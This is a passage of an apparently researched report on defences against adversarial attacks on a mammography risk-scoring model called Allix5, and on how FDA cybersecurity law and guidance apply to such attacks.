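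Other medical studies found that adversarial training reduced performance much less. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, a 2026 study of a model that rates CT image quality, found no significant loss. Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, trained models to distinguish cancer subtypes on microscope slides. Adversarial training lowered the AUC from 0.960 to 0.954 for kidney cancer and from 0.782 to 0.754 for stomach cancer. They trained with perturbations about a tenth as large as Mouton and colleagues', which probably explains part of the difference.

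Even a small performance loss from adversarial training would matter for Allix5. Its AUC of 0.70 was 0.06 above the study's target, and a loss like the one for stomach cancer would erase nearly half of that margin. The loss could be larger if the model depends on patterns that adversarial training removes. Nobody appears to have measured this loss for a breast cancer risk model.

### Can separate normalisation avoid the price?

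Han and colleagues reported that a robust model can be as accurate as an ordinary one. Their method changes a common component called batch normalisation. This takes each feature, v, subtracts its average over a group of images, μ, divides by its standard deviation, s, and applies a learned scale and shift:

γ(v − μ)/s + β

Here β is the learned shift, unrelated to the β in TRADES. Han and colleagues gave the network two sets of these values, one for clean images and one for attacked images. The network used the same remaining weights for both.

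The method was tested on 191,027 chest X-rays and two much smaller sets of knee MRI and lung CT images. Plain adversarial training clearly lowered the AUC on the two small sets and lowered it less on the large one. With separate normalisation, the AUC did not differ significantly from the ordinary model's on any of the three sets. The robust X-ray models also gave better explanations. Six radiologists scored maps of the pixels that most influenced each result, from 0 (useless) to 5. The average was 2.69 for the new method and 0.57 for the ordinary model.

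The evidence for equal accuracy is weaker than it sounds. The main X-ray test used only 202 scans, and Han and colleagues required p below 0.001 to call a difference significant, so they could easily have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. The robust model was worse at recognising pneumonia, which was rare in the training data. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, it was slightly worse for three conditions, including an enlarged heart.

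A more basic difficulty is that someone has to choose which set of values to use for a new image. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested both sets on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to eight grey levels on an 8-bit scale.

| Normalisation used in the test | Clean images | Ten-step projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
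| Values for clean images | 94.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Values for attacked images | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| One shared set | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% |

The network is accurate with one set of values and robust with the other, so a device would need a detector to identify altered mammograms and choose between the sets. An attacker could then target the detector too. The last row suggests that medical studies relying on short gradient attacks may overstate robustness. The network with shared values looked almost as robust as the best one until Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack.

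In pathology, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that separate normalisation gave no more robustness than plain adversarial training. So only a weaker version of Han and colleagues' claim holds up, namely that the loss of accuracy can be small when there is plenty of data and the perturbation budget is small.

### Defences built for breast imaging

The most detailed defence for mammography comes from the University of Pittsburgh. Two papers describe it: the 2024 preprint *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, and *Safe Breast Cancer Diagnosis Resilient to Mammographic Adversarial Samples* by Hao, Arefan and colleagues. Both present the same method and results, so they are evidence for one defence.

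The researchers started with a VGG16 network already trained on everyday photographs and retrained only its last layers. Half of the images in each training group were clean and half were attacked. They also added a term to the loss, meant to favour features that correlate strongly with the diagnosis:

L(robust) = −average of S(|f · y|)

Here f is a feature from the last convolutional layer, y is +1 for cancer and −1 otherwise, and S is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. This term has a weight of 10, and the ordinary loss has a weight of 1.

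The published formula doesn't quite do what they intended. Since y is always +1 or −1, |f · y| equals |f|, so the term rewards any large feature value, whichever diagnosis it supports. That might still help, because a small disturbance matters less when the feature is large.

They tested the method on two data sets. One appears to be the Pittsburgh collection that Zhou, Zuley and colleagues used for their forgeries. The images in that collection were taken on a Hologic Lorad Selenia, one of the two systems Allix5 accepts. The other is a public Chinese collection of 5,202 mammograms from 1,775 women, taken on a GE machine. The table gives the average AUC over five rounds of training and testing.

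| Training method | Pittsburgh, clean | Pittsburgh, attacked | Chinese set, clean | Chinese set, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.692 | 0.588 | 0.649 | 0.415 |
| Attacked images only | 0.617 | 0.569 | 0.455 | 0.437 |
| Half clean, half attacked | 0.657 | 0.596 | 0.678 | 0.663 |
| Half and half, with the new term | 0.693 | 0.678 | 0.688 | 0.673 |
| TRADES | 0.637 | 0.632 | 0.648 | 0.619 |
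| Separate normalisation | 0.541 | 0.547 | 0.547 | 0.555 |

The full method did best in every column without reducing accuracy on clean images. But in the Chinese set, nearly all of the gain came from training on a mix of clean and attacked images, and the new term added only 0.01 to the AUC. The term added 0.08 in the Pittsburgh set, but the AUC without it varied widely between rounds, with a standard deviation of 0.094. The significance tests compare the full method with training on attacked images only, so they don't show whether the new term made a reliable difference.

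The attack was also very weak. Hao and colleagues trained with a budget of 0.01 but attacked with 0.0001, to keep the changes invisible. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is 0.4 of a grey level in a 12-bit file, too little to change any stored pixel value. Such a small change still brought the ordinary model down to 0.415 on the Chinese set, which is alarming. But the robust model has passed only this test, which used seven steps of projected gradient descent. A term that rewards large features could also make the gradient vanish, as large internal scores did in one model that Croce and Hein examined. Ruling that out would require a stronger attack.

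The starting AUC of 0.69 was also modest, compared with the 0.82 that Zhou, Zuley and colleagues' model had reached on individual Pittsburgh images. A defence that works on this model may not work as well on a more accurate one.

Martínez-Martínez and colleagues tried a different design on larger mammograms. Their loss has one term for the diagnosis of the attacked image and another that penalises the model for giving different probabilities for the clean, attacked and contrast-adjusted versions. The method did not reduce accuracy on clean mammograms. They also measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is more relevant to a risk score than accuracy is. Their method had a better Brier score on clean mammograms than the other methods designed to handle contrast changes, but they didn't measure the score under attack.

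A much simpler defence is to train on images with random noise added. *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Breast Cancer Deep Learning Systems* (Li and Liu, 2023) tested this on microscope images of breast tumours. A single-step attack reduced accuracy on cancer images from 98.9% to 11.0% for the ordinary model, and from 96.7% to 27.5% for the one trained with noise. The test included 91 cancer images, so under attack the noise-trained model classified 15 more correctly than the ordinary model but still misclassified most of them.

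### Choosing a different network

Most of the models described so far are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to consider together. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared how the two designs performed under projected gradient descent attacks on kidney cancer slides from 249 patients. The table gives the AUC.

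| Model | No attack | Budget 0.00025 | Budget 0.00075 | Budget 0.0015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (ResNet) | 0.960 | 0.919 | 0.749 | 0.429 |
| Vision transformer | 0.958 | 0.944 | 0.908 | 0.827 |
| ResNet, adversarially trained | 0.954 | 0.951 | 0.944 | 0.932 |
| Vision transformer, adversarially trained | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.922 | 0.906 |

The transformer was far more robust without any special training and just as accurate on clean slides. A larger convolutional network was no better than the ResNet, so size didn't explain the advantage. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues therefore recommend transformers for pathology products.

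The paper's table supports a more cautious conclusion. The adversarially trained ResNet beat both transformers at every budget. For stomach cancer, the adversarially trained transformer did better than the ResNet under the two stronger attacks, so neither design won consistently. The budgets were also tiny. The largest is about 0.4 of an 8-bit grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1. At a budget of 0.1, AutoAttack changed more than half of the answers of every model without adversarial training.

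Vision transformers can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples. In mammography, Zhou, Hao and colleagues attacked a Swin Transformer, a type of vision transformer, and pushed its AUC well below chance. A developer may have good reasons to choose a transformer, but the choice doesn't replace adversarial training or testing.

### Cleaning the image first

Some defences process the image before it reaches the model, without changing the model itself. Blurring, compression or rounding may destroy the attacker's pattern. These steps need little computation and work with any model, but an attacker who knows about them can usually adapt the attack, as the adaptive attacks on rounding showed. *When Background Matters* (2026) tested a new attack on medical vision-language models protected by added noise or by ComDefend, a network that compresses and rebuilds the image, and neither defence stopped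 it. In mammography, blurring could also remove the specks of calcium that the software is supposed to find.

Diffusion purification tries to remove an attacker's pattern from an image using a diffusion model, which learns to turn noisy images into clean ones in many small steps. To purify a mammogram, the software adds enough random noise to mask the pattern, then runs the diffusion model to remove all the noise. The result should look like an ordinary mammogram of the same breast.

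The amount of noise is hard to choose because too little leaves the attack intact, while too much erases fine detail that the diffusion model then has to fill in. The model might smooth away a real cluster of calcium or add a false one. Purification is also hard to test, because its random noise and long chain of calculations can both cause gradient masking. A convincing test would need an attack that averages over the noise and follows the gradient through the whole chain.

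### Combining several models

An ensemble combines the answers of several models. It helps if an image that fools one model doesn't fool the rest, but this is unreliable because adversarial images can transfer between models, especially models of similar design trained on the same patients. An attacker who has all the models can also average their gradients and attack them together.

Ensembles seem more useful for recovering accuracy. Bunzel's comparison includes 98 robust CIFAR-10 models, tested against attacks that could change each pixel by up to eight 8-bit grey levels. The most accurate model on clean photographs, at 95.2%, combined a robust classifier with an ordinary one. The ordinary classifier can still be a weak point, so testers need to attack the combined model.

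*Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026) combines defences within one network by adding random noise and random filters. The network outperformed other defences by up to 9.3% on six medical data sets. It kept an advantage when the attack went from 10 to 100 steps, but adding steps is not, by itself, an adequate test of a network with random parts.

Developers have begun to apply adversarial training to larger models. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applied it to vision-language models that answer questions about medical images. Under projected gradient descent attacks, ordinary fine-tuned models fell to about 25% accuracy, while the adversarially trained ones stayed accurate. No defence published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have been tested on full-size mammograms or on a mammography foundation model. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues came closest, using 1,024-pixel images.

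### Guarantees from randomised smoothing

A better attack may defeat any of these defences. Certified robustness replaces testing with a proof that no change within a stated size can alter the model's answer. Randomised smoothing is the method that works on large networks, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

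The software makes many copies of the image and adds different random noise to each, with a standard deviation of σ per pixel. The model classifies every copy, and the most common answer wins. Let pA be the share of votes for the winner and pB the share for the runner-up. The answer can't change as long as the L2 size of the alteration is below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative standard normal distribution. It converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28.

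If σ is 0.25 and the vote is 90% to 10%, R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or 0.32. Spread evenly over a million pixels, an L2 change of 0.32 is 0.00032 per pixel, or about 1.3 grey levels in a 12-bit file. On a full mammogram of 12 million pixels, the change is about 0.4 of a grey level per pixel.

The proof uses the least favourable model that could produce the same vote. For two classes, this is a linear model whose boundary is perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the image. Moving the image a distance r towards that boundary lowers the winner's support, measured in standard deviations, by r/σ. In the example, a change of 0.16 could lower the vote from 90% to 74% at worst, and a change of 0.32 could lower it to 50%. Any real model with the same vote does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for any network design.

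#### What the guarantee costs

The noise has to be far larger than the changes it protects against. With σ at 0.25, it typically changes a pixel by about 1,000 grey levels in a 12-bit file, nearly 800 times the 1.3 levels the guarantee covers. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet show the effect on accuracy. The certified figure is the share of photographs that the model classifies correctly with a guarantee of at least the stated radius.

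| Noise (σ) | Ordinary accuracy | Guaranteed L2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise, because the shapes in them cover more pixels and the noise averages out. That should help with a large mass in a mammogram, but much less with a speck of calcium only a few pixels wide.

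Smoothing is also slow, which *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls its main weakness. The software can only estimate pA from a sample, so it must use a cautious lower limit. If 100 noisy copies all get the same answer, the 99.9% lower limit for pA is 93.3%, which gives a radius of 0.38 when σ is 0.25. If 10,000 copies all got the same answer, the radius would rise only to 0.80. There might be time for that many runs when a risk score can wait overnight, but not in triage.

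A denoiser can recover some of the lost accuracy. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023) describes earlier work that put a denoiser in front of a ready-made classifier and obtained better guarantees than the classifier had alone. Later work used diffusion models as the denoiser. Unlike ordinary purification, this method still provides a proof of robustness, because it takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. *Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) applied randomised smoothing to software that outlines organs and lesions.

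#### A guarantee for a risk score

Smoothing also works for models that predict a number, as *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) explains. The software averages the scores of the noisy copies instead of counting votes. A result cited by Cohen and colleagues limits how far this average can move. If the image changes by an L2 distance of r, Φ⁻¹(average score) shifts by at most r/σ.

If a woman's average score is 1.2% and σ is again 0.25, an attacker needs an L2 change of at least 0.25 × 0.14, or about 0.034, to move her score to the 1.7% threshold, because Φ⁻¹ is −2.26 for 1.2% and −2.12 for 1.7%. Spread evenly over a million pixels, that is 0.14 of a grey level per pixel. For a change of 0.32, the radius in the earlier example, the method guarantees only that her score stays below about 16%. These are worst-case limits, and a real model's score would probably move much less, but a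 guarantee this loose is of little use for a score that matters between 1% and 3%.

Smoothing would also change the model's scores, because its average output over very noisy copies of a mammogram may not match its output for the clean image, so the developer would have to check calibration again. *CalCErt* (2026) takes a first step towards certifying calibration under attack in medical image classification, a problem it describes as previously unexplored in medical imaging.

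#### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same when the image changes by less than R, measured in L2, so a wrong answer can also be certified. If someone has already altered the image by less than R, the certificate still helps, because the original would have received the same answer. If the alteration was larger, the software may certify a false result.

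Forging image content usually changes the image by far more than the certified radius. Hiding a small mass might take roughly a tenth of full scale change across a patch of 50 by 50 pixels. That is an L2 change of 5, about 16 times the radius in the example. A larger radius would not help, because a model that gives the same answer with and without the mass is useless for diagnosis. Certificates also don't cover a swapped file or an edited result message.

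### Measures outside the model

Hospitals and manufacturers can make attacks harder without changing the model, starting with access control. Few accounts need permission to overwrite a stored mammogram, and the AI software needs only to read images and send results. In the hospital that Mirsky and colleagues tested, an intruder could have used captured staff passwords, so requiring a second proof of identity would help. These measures do not prevent a clinic from altering its own images.

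The manufacturer can also limit how many times anyone can score the same exam, which would hinder attacks that rely on trial and error but not those prepared on a substitute model. Limiting each exam to three scores and recording repeated requests would barely affect honest users.

Simple input checks can catch crude tampering. Allix5 accepts four standard views from two Hologic systems, so its software could check that the image size, bit depth and noise match the machine named in the header, and that all four views appear to show the same woman. These checks might catch a swapped or carelessly forged image, but they would miss a small adversarial change. Where the X-ray unit supports them, digital signatures are stronger evidence that an image is unaltered.

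Human review works best when the radiologist reads the mammogram before seeing the software's answer, because a false result then can't influence the first reading. Review does little for a risk score, because the radiologist can't tell from the image whether the score is right.

A hospital can compare a woman's risk score with scores from her earlier exams. It could run the current version of the software on last year's mammogram too, so that a software update doesn't look like a change in the woman. A jump from 1.2% to 6% would justify a second look, but a move from 1.2% to 1.9% probably would not, since repeat exams can differ by that much. But Zhou, Hao and colleagues' attack shows that an attacker with access to the earlier exam can choose an altered image that stays close to it.

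Random audits avoid that problem. The hospital saves a protected copy of each exam as it leaves the X-ray unit, runs the software on a random sample of those copies, and compares the scores with the original results. If the software always gives the same score for the same file, any difference means that the image, the result or the software has changed. If someone has altered 1% of a clinic's exams, checking 300 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 10 in a million are altered, the chance falls to 0.3%, and the hospital would have to compare every file automatically. An audit also can't detect a change made before the protected copy existed, so an insurer that suspects the clinic itself would need images signed inside the X-ray unit.

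## Why US regulators treat robustness as cybersecurity

A manufacturer could treat a model's sensitivity to small pixel changes as an accuracy problem and report it with the clinical results. In the United States, the subject usually comes up in the cybersecurity part of an application, next to encryption and passwords. The FDA has not set out its reasons in one place, but its documents support an argument that runs roughly like this:

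1. An adversarial example is a deliberate act, not an accident.
2. It corrupts data that the device relies on.
3. The false output can harm a patient.
4. The law requires manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet to give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity.
5. A manufacturer therefore has to deal with adversarial examples as part of that assurance.

The last step is the least certain, because the statute doesn't mention adversarial examples and the FDA document that describes attacks of this kind is still a draft.

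### What intent changes

An adversarial example is usually defined as deliberate, and that changes how its risk can be estimated. Safety engineers normally combine the severity of a failure with how often it happens. That works for a rare accidental fault, but an attacker can cause the same fault whenever it is useful to them.

This reasoning appears in the FDA's final guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, issued on 3 February 2026. The FDA holds that nobody can work out the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident from historical data. It recommends a security risk assessment, separate from the safety assessment, that is based on exploitability (how easily someone could use a weakness). The absence of known attacks on a mammography product would therefore count for little in such an assessment.

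### Is robustness just performance?

In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA recommends testing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data and conditions of use" as part of performance validation, but it covers deliberate manipulation in a separate section on cybersecurity. The same model weights may be at fault in both cases. A sceptic could therefore argue that a model whose answer changes when pixels move by 4 grey levels is simply not very good, and that the FDA's clinical reviewers should handle this like any other inaccuracy.

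The division makes sense because ordinary variation and deliberate attacks need different tests. Even with ten times as many exams, Allix5's clinical study would not have shown how the software handles an image that only an attacker would construct.

The boundary between cybersecurity and device performance is less clear in practice. The FDA accepts that cybersecurity failures can be unintentional, and adversarial training, the usual defense against adversarial examples, can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The application therefore needs a radiologist to judge whether resisting an attack justifies a loss of 0.02 in AUC, and a security specialist to judge whether the attack was well designed.

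Vulnerability to adversarial examples is a performance flaw, but ordinary performance testing would not find it. Treating it as a cybersecurity problem also gives manufacturers duties that poor accuracy alone would not, including producing a threat model and a plan for disclosing and repairing weaknesses after release.

### Would access controls be enough?

In the 2026 guidance, the FDA defines integrity as the property of data being accurate and complete, without improper or malicious modification. A mammogram that an intruder alters in the PACS or on the network clearly lacks integrity under this definition. Other manipulations fit the definition less well because the file is exactly what the X-ray unit recorded. For example, a clinic might repeat a view and submit the version with the higher score, or someone might stick a small object to the skin before the exam.

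If every attack broke the integrity of a file, a manufacturer might not need a robust model. It could instead require signed images, restrict who can write to the archive, and reject anything that failed the check. This is a serious objection, and one of the FDA's best-known recommendations does not resolve it. The agency advises manufacturers to assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can "alter, drop, and replay packets", the small units in which data travel. A valid signature check would catch an altered image even on such a network, so the assumption supports the use of signatures more strongly than it supports adversarial training.

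In its advice on data integrity, the FDA warns that cryptographic checks "do not verify data validity". A signature can prove that a file came from a particular X-ray unit, but not that its content is a valid input to the model. The FDA therefore also recommends checking that outside data are well formed and within safe ranges. This helps against crude tampering, but an adversarial mammogram would pass because it is a well-formed file with ordinary pixel values.

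Whether access controls are enough depends on the attacker. If every image were signed at capture, an outsider would struggle to deliver an adversarial example to Allix5. But few hospitals had such signatures in 2020, and they don't stop a clinic from manipulating the exam itself. A manufacturer also can't add them to another company's X-ray unit, but it can change its own model.

### How much harm is enough?

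The FDA defines patient harm as injury or damage to health, including death. A falsely low risk score could cause such harm if it led a woman to miss an MRI scan that would have found a cancer early.

Tampering would do only slight harm to many women near a guideline threshold. The argument still holds, but this affects how much work a manufacturer should have to do. The FDA expects more cybersecurity documentation for devices with higher cybersecurity risk, which it assesses separately from the risk of ordinary software faults, so a device can rate low on one and high on the other. For example, the Allix5 summary on Innolitics refers to the "basic" level of software documentation, which does not indicate how exposed the device is to attack.

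The FDA also asks manufacturers to consider how one attack could harm many patients at once. For a risk score, a pattern that slightly shifts thousands of results may be a greater concern than a single large error.

### What the law requires

Three FDA-related documents bear on the question, and they do not have the same force.

| Document | Status | Treatment of adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
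| Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding law, in effect since 29 March 2023 | Does not name them, but requires reasonable assurance of cybersecurity |
| *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices*, 3 February 2026 | Final guidance, not binding | Gives general advice on data integrity, threat models and testing |
| *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, 7 January 2025 | Draft guidance, not binding | Describes model evasion and suggests defences |

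Congress added section 524B in December 2022. It applies to "cyber devices", meaning devices that include software, can connect to the internet, and have technological characteristics that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats. The Congressional Research Service expects many AI-enabled devices to meet this definition (*FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026).

The FDA interprets "can connect" broadly. A USB port is enough, even if the manufacturer never intended it to be used to go online. Allix5 receives images from a PACS and returns scores over a network, so it easily meets the definition.

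A manufacturer that applies to market a cyber device has to meet three main requirements:

- It must submit a plan to monitor, identify and address weaknesses after release, including a procedure for disclosing them.
- It must "design, develop, and maintain processes and procedures" that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, and it must provide updates and patches.
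- It must supply a software bill of materials, a list of the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the product.

The duty to give reasonable assurance is the one that could cover adversarial examples. Failing to meet it is a prohibited act under the same statute. "Reasonable assurance" does not mean proof, and the FDA acknowledges that no device can be completely secure. The law does not set a minimum robust accuracy for models.

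#### From the statute to the model

Applying a cybersecurity duty to adversarial examples takes some interpretation. The FDA's guidance defines a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in, among other things, an information system or its implementation. A model that gives a false score after a tiny pixel change seems to meet that definition.

Security specialists outside medicine already use such a category. The Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software and hardware weakness types, has an entry for recognition systems that do not properly detect or handle adversarial changes to their inputs. GCVE's *CWE-1039* reproduces the entry and lists a 2023 flaw in Snort, a detection engine in several Cisco products, that could let a remote attacker bypass security policies. The Snort flaw does not involve medical images, but the entry supports treating a model's sensitivity to manipulated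 inputs as a security weakness.

Section 524B also requires applicants to submit the information the FDA asks for to confirm that a cyber device meets the requirements. A reviewer can therefore ask about adversarial examples before the draft becomes final, although the applicant may propose a different way of showing that the device is secure.

Inadequate cybersecurity data can keep a product off the market. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA describes central nursing station software that lacks the encryption needed to resist a newly identified threat. If the manufacturer could not supply adequate data, the agency would probably find the software not substantially equivalent to the earlier device. No published example involves an adversarial attack, but the same reasoning could apply.

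Section 524B applies only when a manufacturer has to submit an application to the FDA. AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the agency rejected a case for exempting four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review. An exemption would have meant that section 524B no longer applied to those devices. The FDA's general cybersecurity recommendations would still have applied, but they don't have the same legal force.

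### What the 2026 guidance adds

The February 2026 guidance replaced a version from June 2025, partly to match new quality-system rules. It covers device software in general, and the FDA says its security objectives apply to devices containing AI. "Should" in the document indicates a recommendation, so a manufacturer can use another approach if it satisfies the law.

The FDA recommends that a manufacturer begin with a threat model of the whole system, not just the product. For Allix5, the system would include the PACS, the hospital network and the server that delivers updates. The manufacturer then assesses each risk before and after adding a defence, and links each risk to a test. If the manufacturer leaves a risk for the hospital to manage, perhaps by limiting who can overwrite images, it should tell the hospital clearly and make sure the staff can do it.

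The recommended tests include attempts at misuse, malformed inputs, code analysis, and penetration testing. Robustness appears briefly among the tests for malformed and unexpected inputs. None of the tests specifically targets a model's predictions, so a manufacturer could complete them all without finding out how much the model's score can change when pixels change by a few grey levels.

Some of the advice would still improve an adversarial test. The FDA asks for penetration test reports that describe the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and duration of the work, the methods and the results. The same details would help a reviewer judge whether a failed attack on a mammography model is evidence of robustness. The failure is much weaker evidence if the people who built the defence spent a week on the attack than if outside specialists spent a month on it with full access to the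 weights.

### What the 2025 draft adds

The draft on AI-enabled devices addresses adversarial examples more directly. In section XII, the FDA lists seven ways cyber threats could affect AI: data poisoning, model inversion or stealing, model evasion, data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift. Of these, model evasion covers adversarial examples, and the draft describes its effect as "incorrect classifications".

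That wording suits a diagnostic model better than Allix5, which produces a percentage rather than a classification. An attack that raises a woman's score from 1.2% to 1.9% changes her category only when someone compares the score with a guideline. The manufacturer of a risk score would have to decide for itself how large a shift counts as evasion.

The FDA uses the term "adversarial examples" in the draft's description of model bias, where it warns that attackers could use them to exploit known biases. This matters for a product whose calibration differs between groups of women, because an attacker might find it easier to push scores further in a direction where they are already wrong, though nobody has tested this on Allix5.

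The FDA recommends four kinds of information in the application:

- any AI-specific additions to the threat model, risk assessment, labelling and related documents;
- an explanation of why the cybersecurity tests are appropriate for the model's risks, with fuzz testing and penetration testing as the minimum;
- a security use case view, which is a diagram and description of how the system protects a particular function;
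- a description of controls against data leakage, such as access limits and encryption.

Fuzz and penetration tests can both miss a valid mammogram that the model scores wrongly. A manufacturer whose threat model includes model evasion would therefore struggle to explain why those two tests were enough, which makes the regulators' request for an explanation more useful than their minimum list of tests.

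The FDA suggests defending against adversarial examples with adversarial training and "strict input verification checks" that confirm the data follow expected patterns. It does not say which attacks to train against, how large the changes to the input should be, or what result is good enough.

The agency advises manufacturers that use adversarial training to consider its effect on accuracy and explain how they manage the trade-off. For a risk score, a good explanation would compare AUC and calibration before and after training, including in groups where calibration was already weak. The overall AUC could stay the same while the scores became less accurate for women under 50, for example.

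#### Still a draft

The FDA had not finalised the draft guidance by early December 2026. It had put the guidance on its B-list for fiscal year 2026, meaning it would publish it if resources permitted. In spring 2026, Michelle Tarver, director of the FDA's device centre, said staff were considering the public comments and planned to issue a final version, according to MedTech Dive (2026). In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the guidance had become a top priority for fiscal year 2027.

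The final version may differ from the draft. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that the two main US associations of device manufacturers asked the FDA to align the draft with its other guidance. Industry critics also objected that the draft takes a one-size-fits-all approach aimed at complex AI devices. The cybersecurity section will need revision in any case, because it refers manufacturers to 2023 guidance that the FDA has since replaced twice.

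### The AAMI report and the questions applicants receive

Manufacturers can also consult CR515:2025, a report on the cybersecurity of machine-learning devices from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which develops standards for medical technology. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* describes it as a guide to threat modelling that covers 15 types of threat, at stages from collecting training data to using the finished model.

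One of the 15 is adversarial evasion, the use of crafted inputs to make a running model misclassify. Others include poisoned training data, compromised machine-learning libraries, and attacks on the integrity of the output. An output attack would include an intruder rewriting Allix5's result message, which is easier than fooling the model. Listing both should help a manufacturer avoid spending its whole budget on evasion, the more interesting problem.

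The FDA has recognised the CR515 report, so manufacturers can refer to it in their applications, though they don't have to follow it. CR515 supplements SW96, AAMI's standard for managing security risks throughout a device's life, with threats and defences specific to machine learning.

Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device companies, says it has seen a "dramatic increase" in FDA cybersecurity questions specific to AI. Some companies were surprised to receive detailed questions about products that have only a USB port and do not connect to the internet. The firm gives no numbers, and its examples concern data management, data poisoning and access to personal data. Its account is good evidence that reviewers already ask about AI security, but it does not show how often they ask about adversarial examples.

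### What the Allix5 record contains

The FDA received Clairity's application on 6 September 2024, four months before it published its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. The public record does not show whether Clairity included adversarial examples from the start or added them after a reviewer asked about them. Either way, the file for this authorised product covered adversarial examples when the FDA had published at most draft guidance on them.

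The decision summary on Innolitics has two sentences on cybersecurity, which state that the documentation shows the device meets all the requirements of section 524B and list what the documentation includes. The table matches the main items with the requirements they seem to serve.

| Item in the summary | Closest requirement in section 524B |
|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | A list of software components |
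| Post-market cyber vulnerabilities | A plan to find and address weaknesses after release |
| Threat model, risk management, cyber testing | Processes that give reasonable assurance of cybersecurity |
| "Validation and mitigation of adversarial examples" | The same general duty, as applied to this device |

The list includes both the bill of materials and adversarial validation, but of the two, Congress required only the bill of materials by name. Adversarial examples are there because Clairity, the FDA or both considered them relevant to the general duty. The summary is therefore a useful precedent, but it does not bind the next applicant.

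The phrase probably means that Clairity tested the model against adversarial examples and took some measure to reduce their effect. The test could have been a thorough white-box attack on all four images or a single gradient step on a few dozen exams. The mitigation could have been adversarial training, an input check, or an instruction to hospitals to protect their PACS. The summary doesn't give the attack method, perturbation budget, number of exams or result.

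For the test of ordinary repeat exams, the same document gives the number of exams and the average change in score. Similar detail about the adversarial test would have helped hospitals without necessarily helping attackers much. For example, Clairity could have reported the share of women whose scores crossed 1.7% at a stated budget without revealing the model's weights or the altered images.

This omission is consistent with the FDA's own standards. The agency's 2025 draft lists six kinds of information that a public summary should contain, including the type of model, the data, and how the manufacturer will update the model. Cybersecurity test results are not on the list, and manufacturers can leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Readers therefore cannot tell from a sparse public summary whether the testing was excellent or perfunctory.

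#### The special controls

When the FDA creates a new class of moderate-risk device through the De Novo route, it sets special controls, the conditions that every later device of that type must also meet. The order for Allix5 places its special controls in a new regulation, 21 CFR 892.8500. They cover clinical testing, software documentation, labelling and monitoring after release. The FDA does not mention cybersecurity or adversarial examples in any of them.

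None of the controls requires the manufacturer to test the model with a deliberate attack. The closest ones require evidence that the output is reproducible across different equipment and patient positions and that the software checks whether images are adequate for processing, as well as a hazard analysis.

The omission may be deliberate, because Section 524B already applies to the application for any cyber device and a special control that repeated it would add little. A control on adversarial testing, however, would have required each later manufacturer to produce the same kind of evidence. Without one, a later manufacturer has to meet the general duty in the statute, and the FDA decides during review whether the evidence is sufficient.

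Allix5 has had few comparable devices. In June 2026, Innolitics still listed it as the only device under its product code, and DeepHealth's Mammo Risk followed in November. When the FDA reviews a 510(k) application, it considers whether the new device has cybersecurity risks that the earlier device did not. Clairity's tests could therefore become a benchmark for products that use Allix5 as their comparison, even though competitors can't see the tests because they are unpublished.

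### Duties after release

Section 524B requires the manufacturer to have a plan for finding, disclosing and correcting new weaknesses after a device is authorised. The FDA recommends that the plan name the people responsible, the sources they will watch, and how long they expect a patch to take. It also advises repeating security tests at intervals that suit the risk, such as once a year. For a mammography model, the repeat tests should include attacks published since the last test, because a defence that resisted attacks from 2025 may fail against newer ones.

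The special controls for Allix5 give Clairity a second monitoring duty, which is to check how the device performs in real use, look for the source of any change, and tell users about its current performance.

Risk scores are particularly hard to monitor. In the 2025 draft, the FDA notes that users may be less likely to notice a change in performance when the output is a prognosis, because different professionals may handle the score and the follow-up. The agency suggests monitoring the input data for shifts and for corruption before it reaches the model. Clairity could run these checks within days, whereas cancer outcomes take years to appear.

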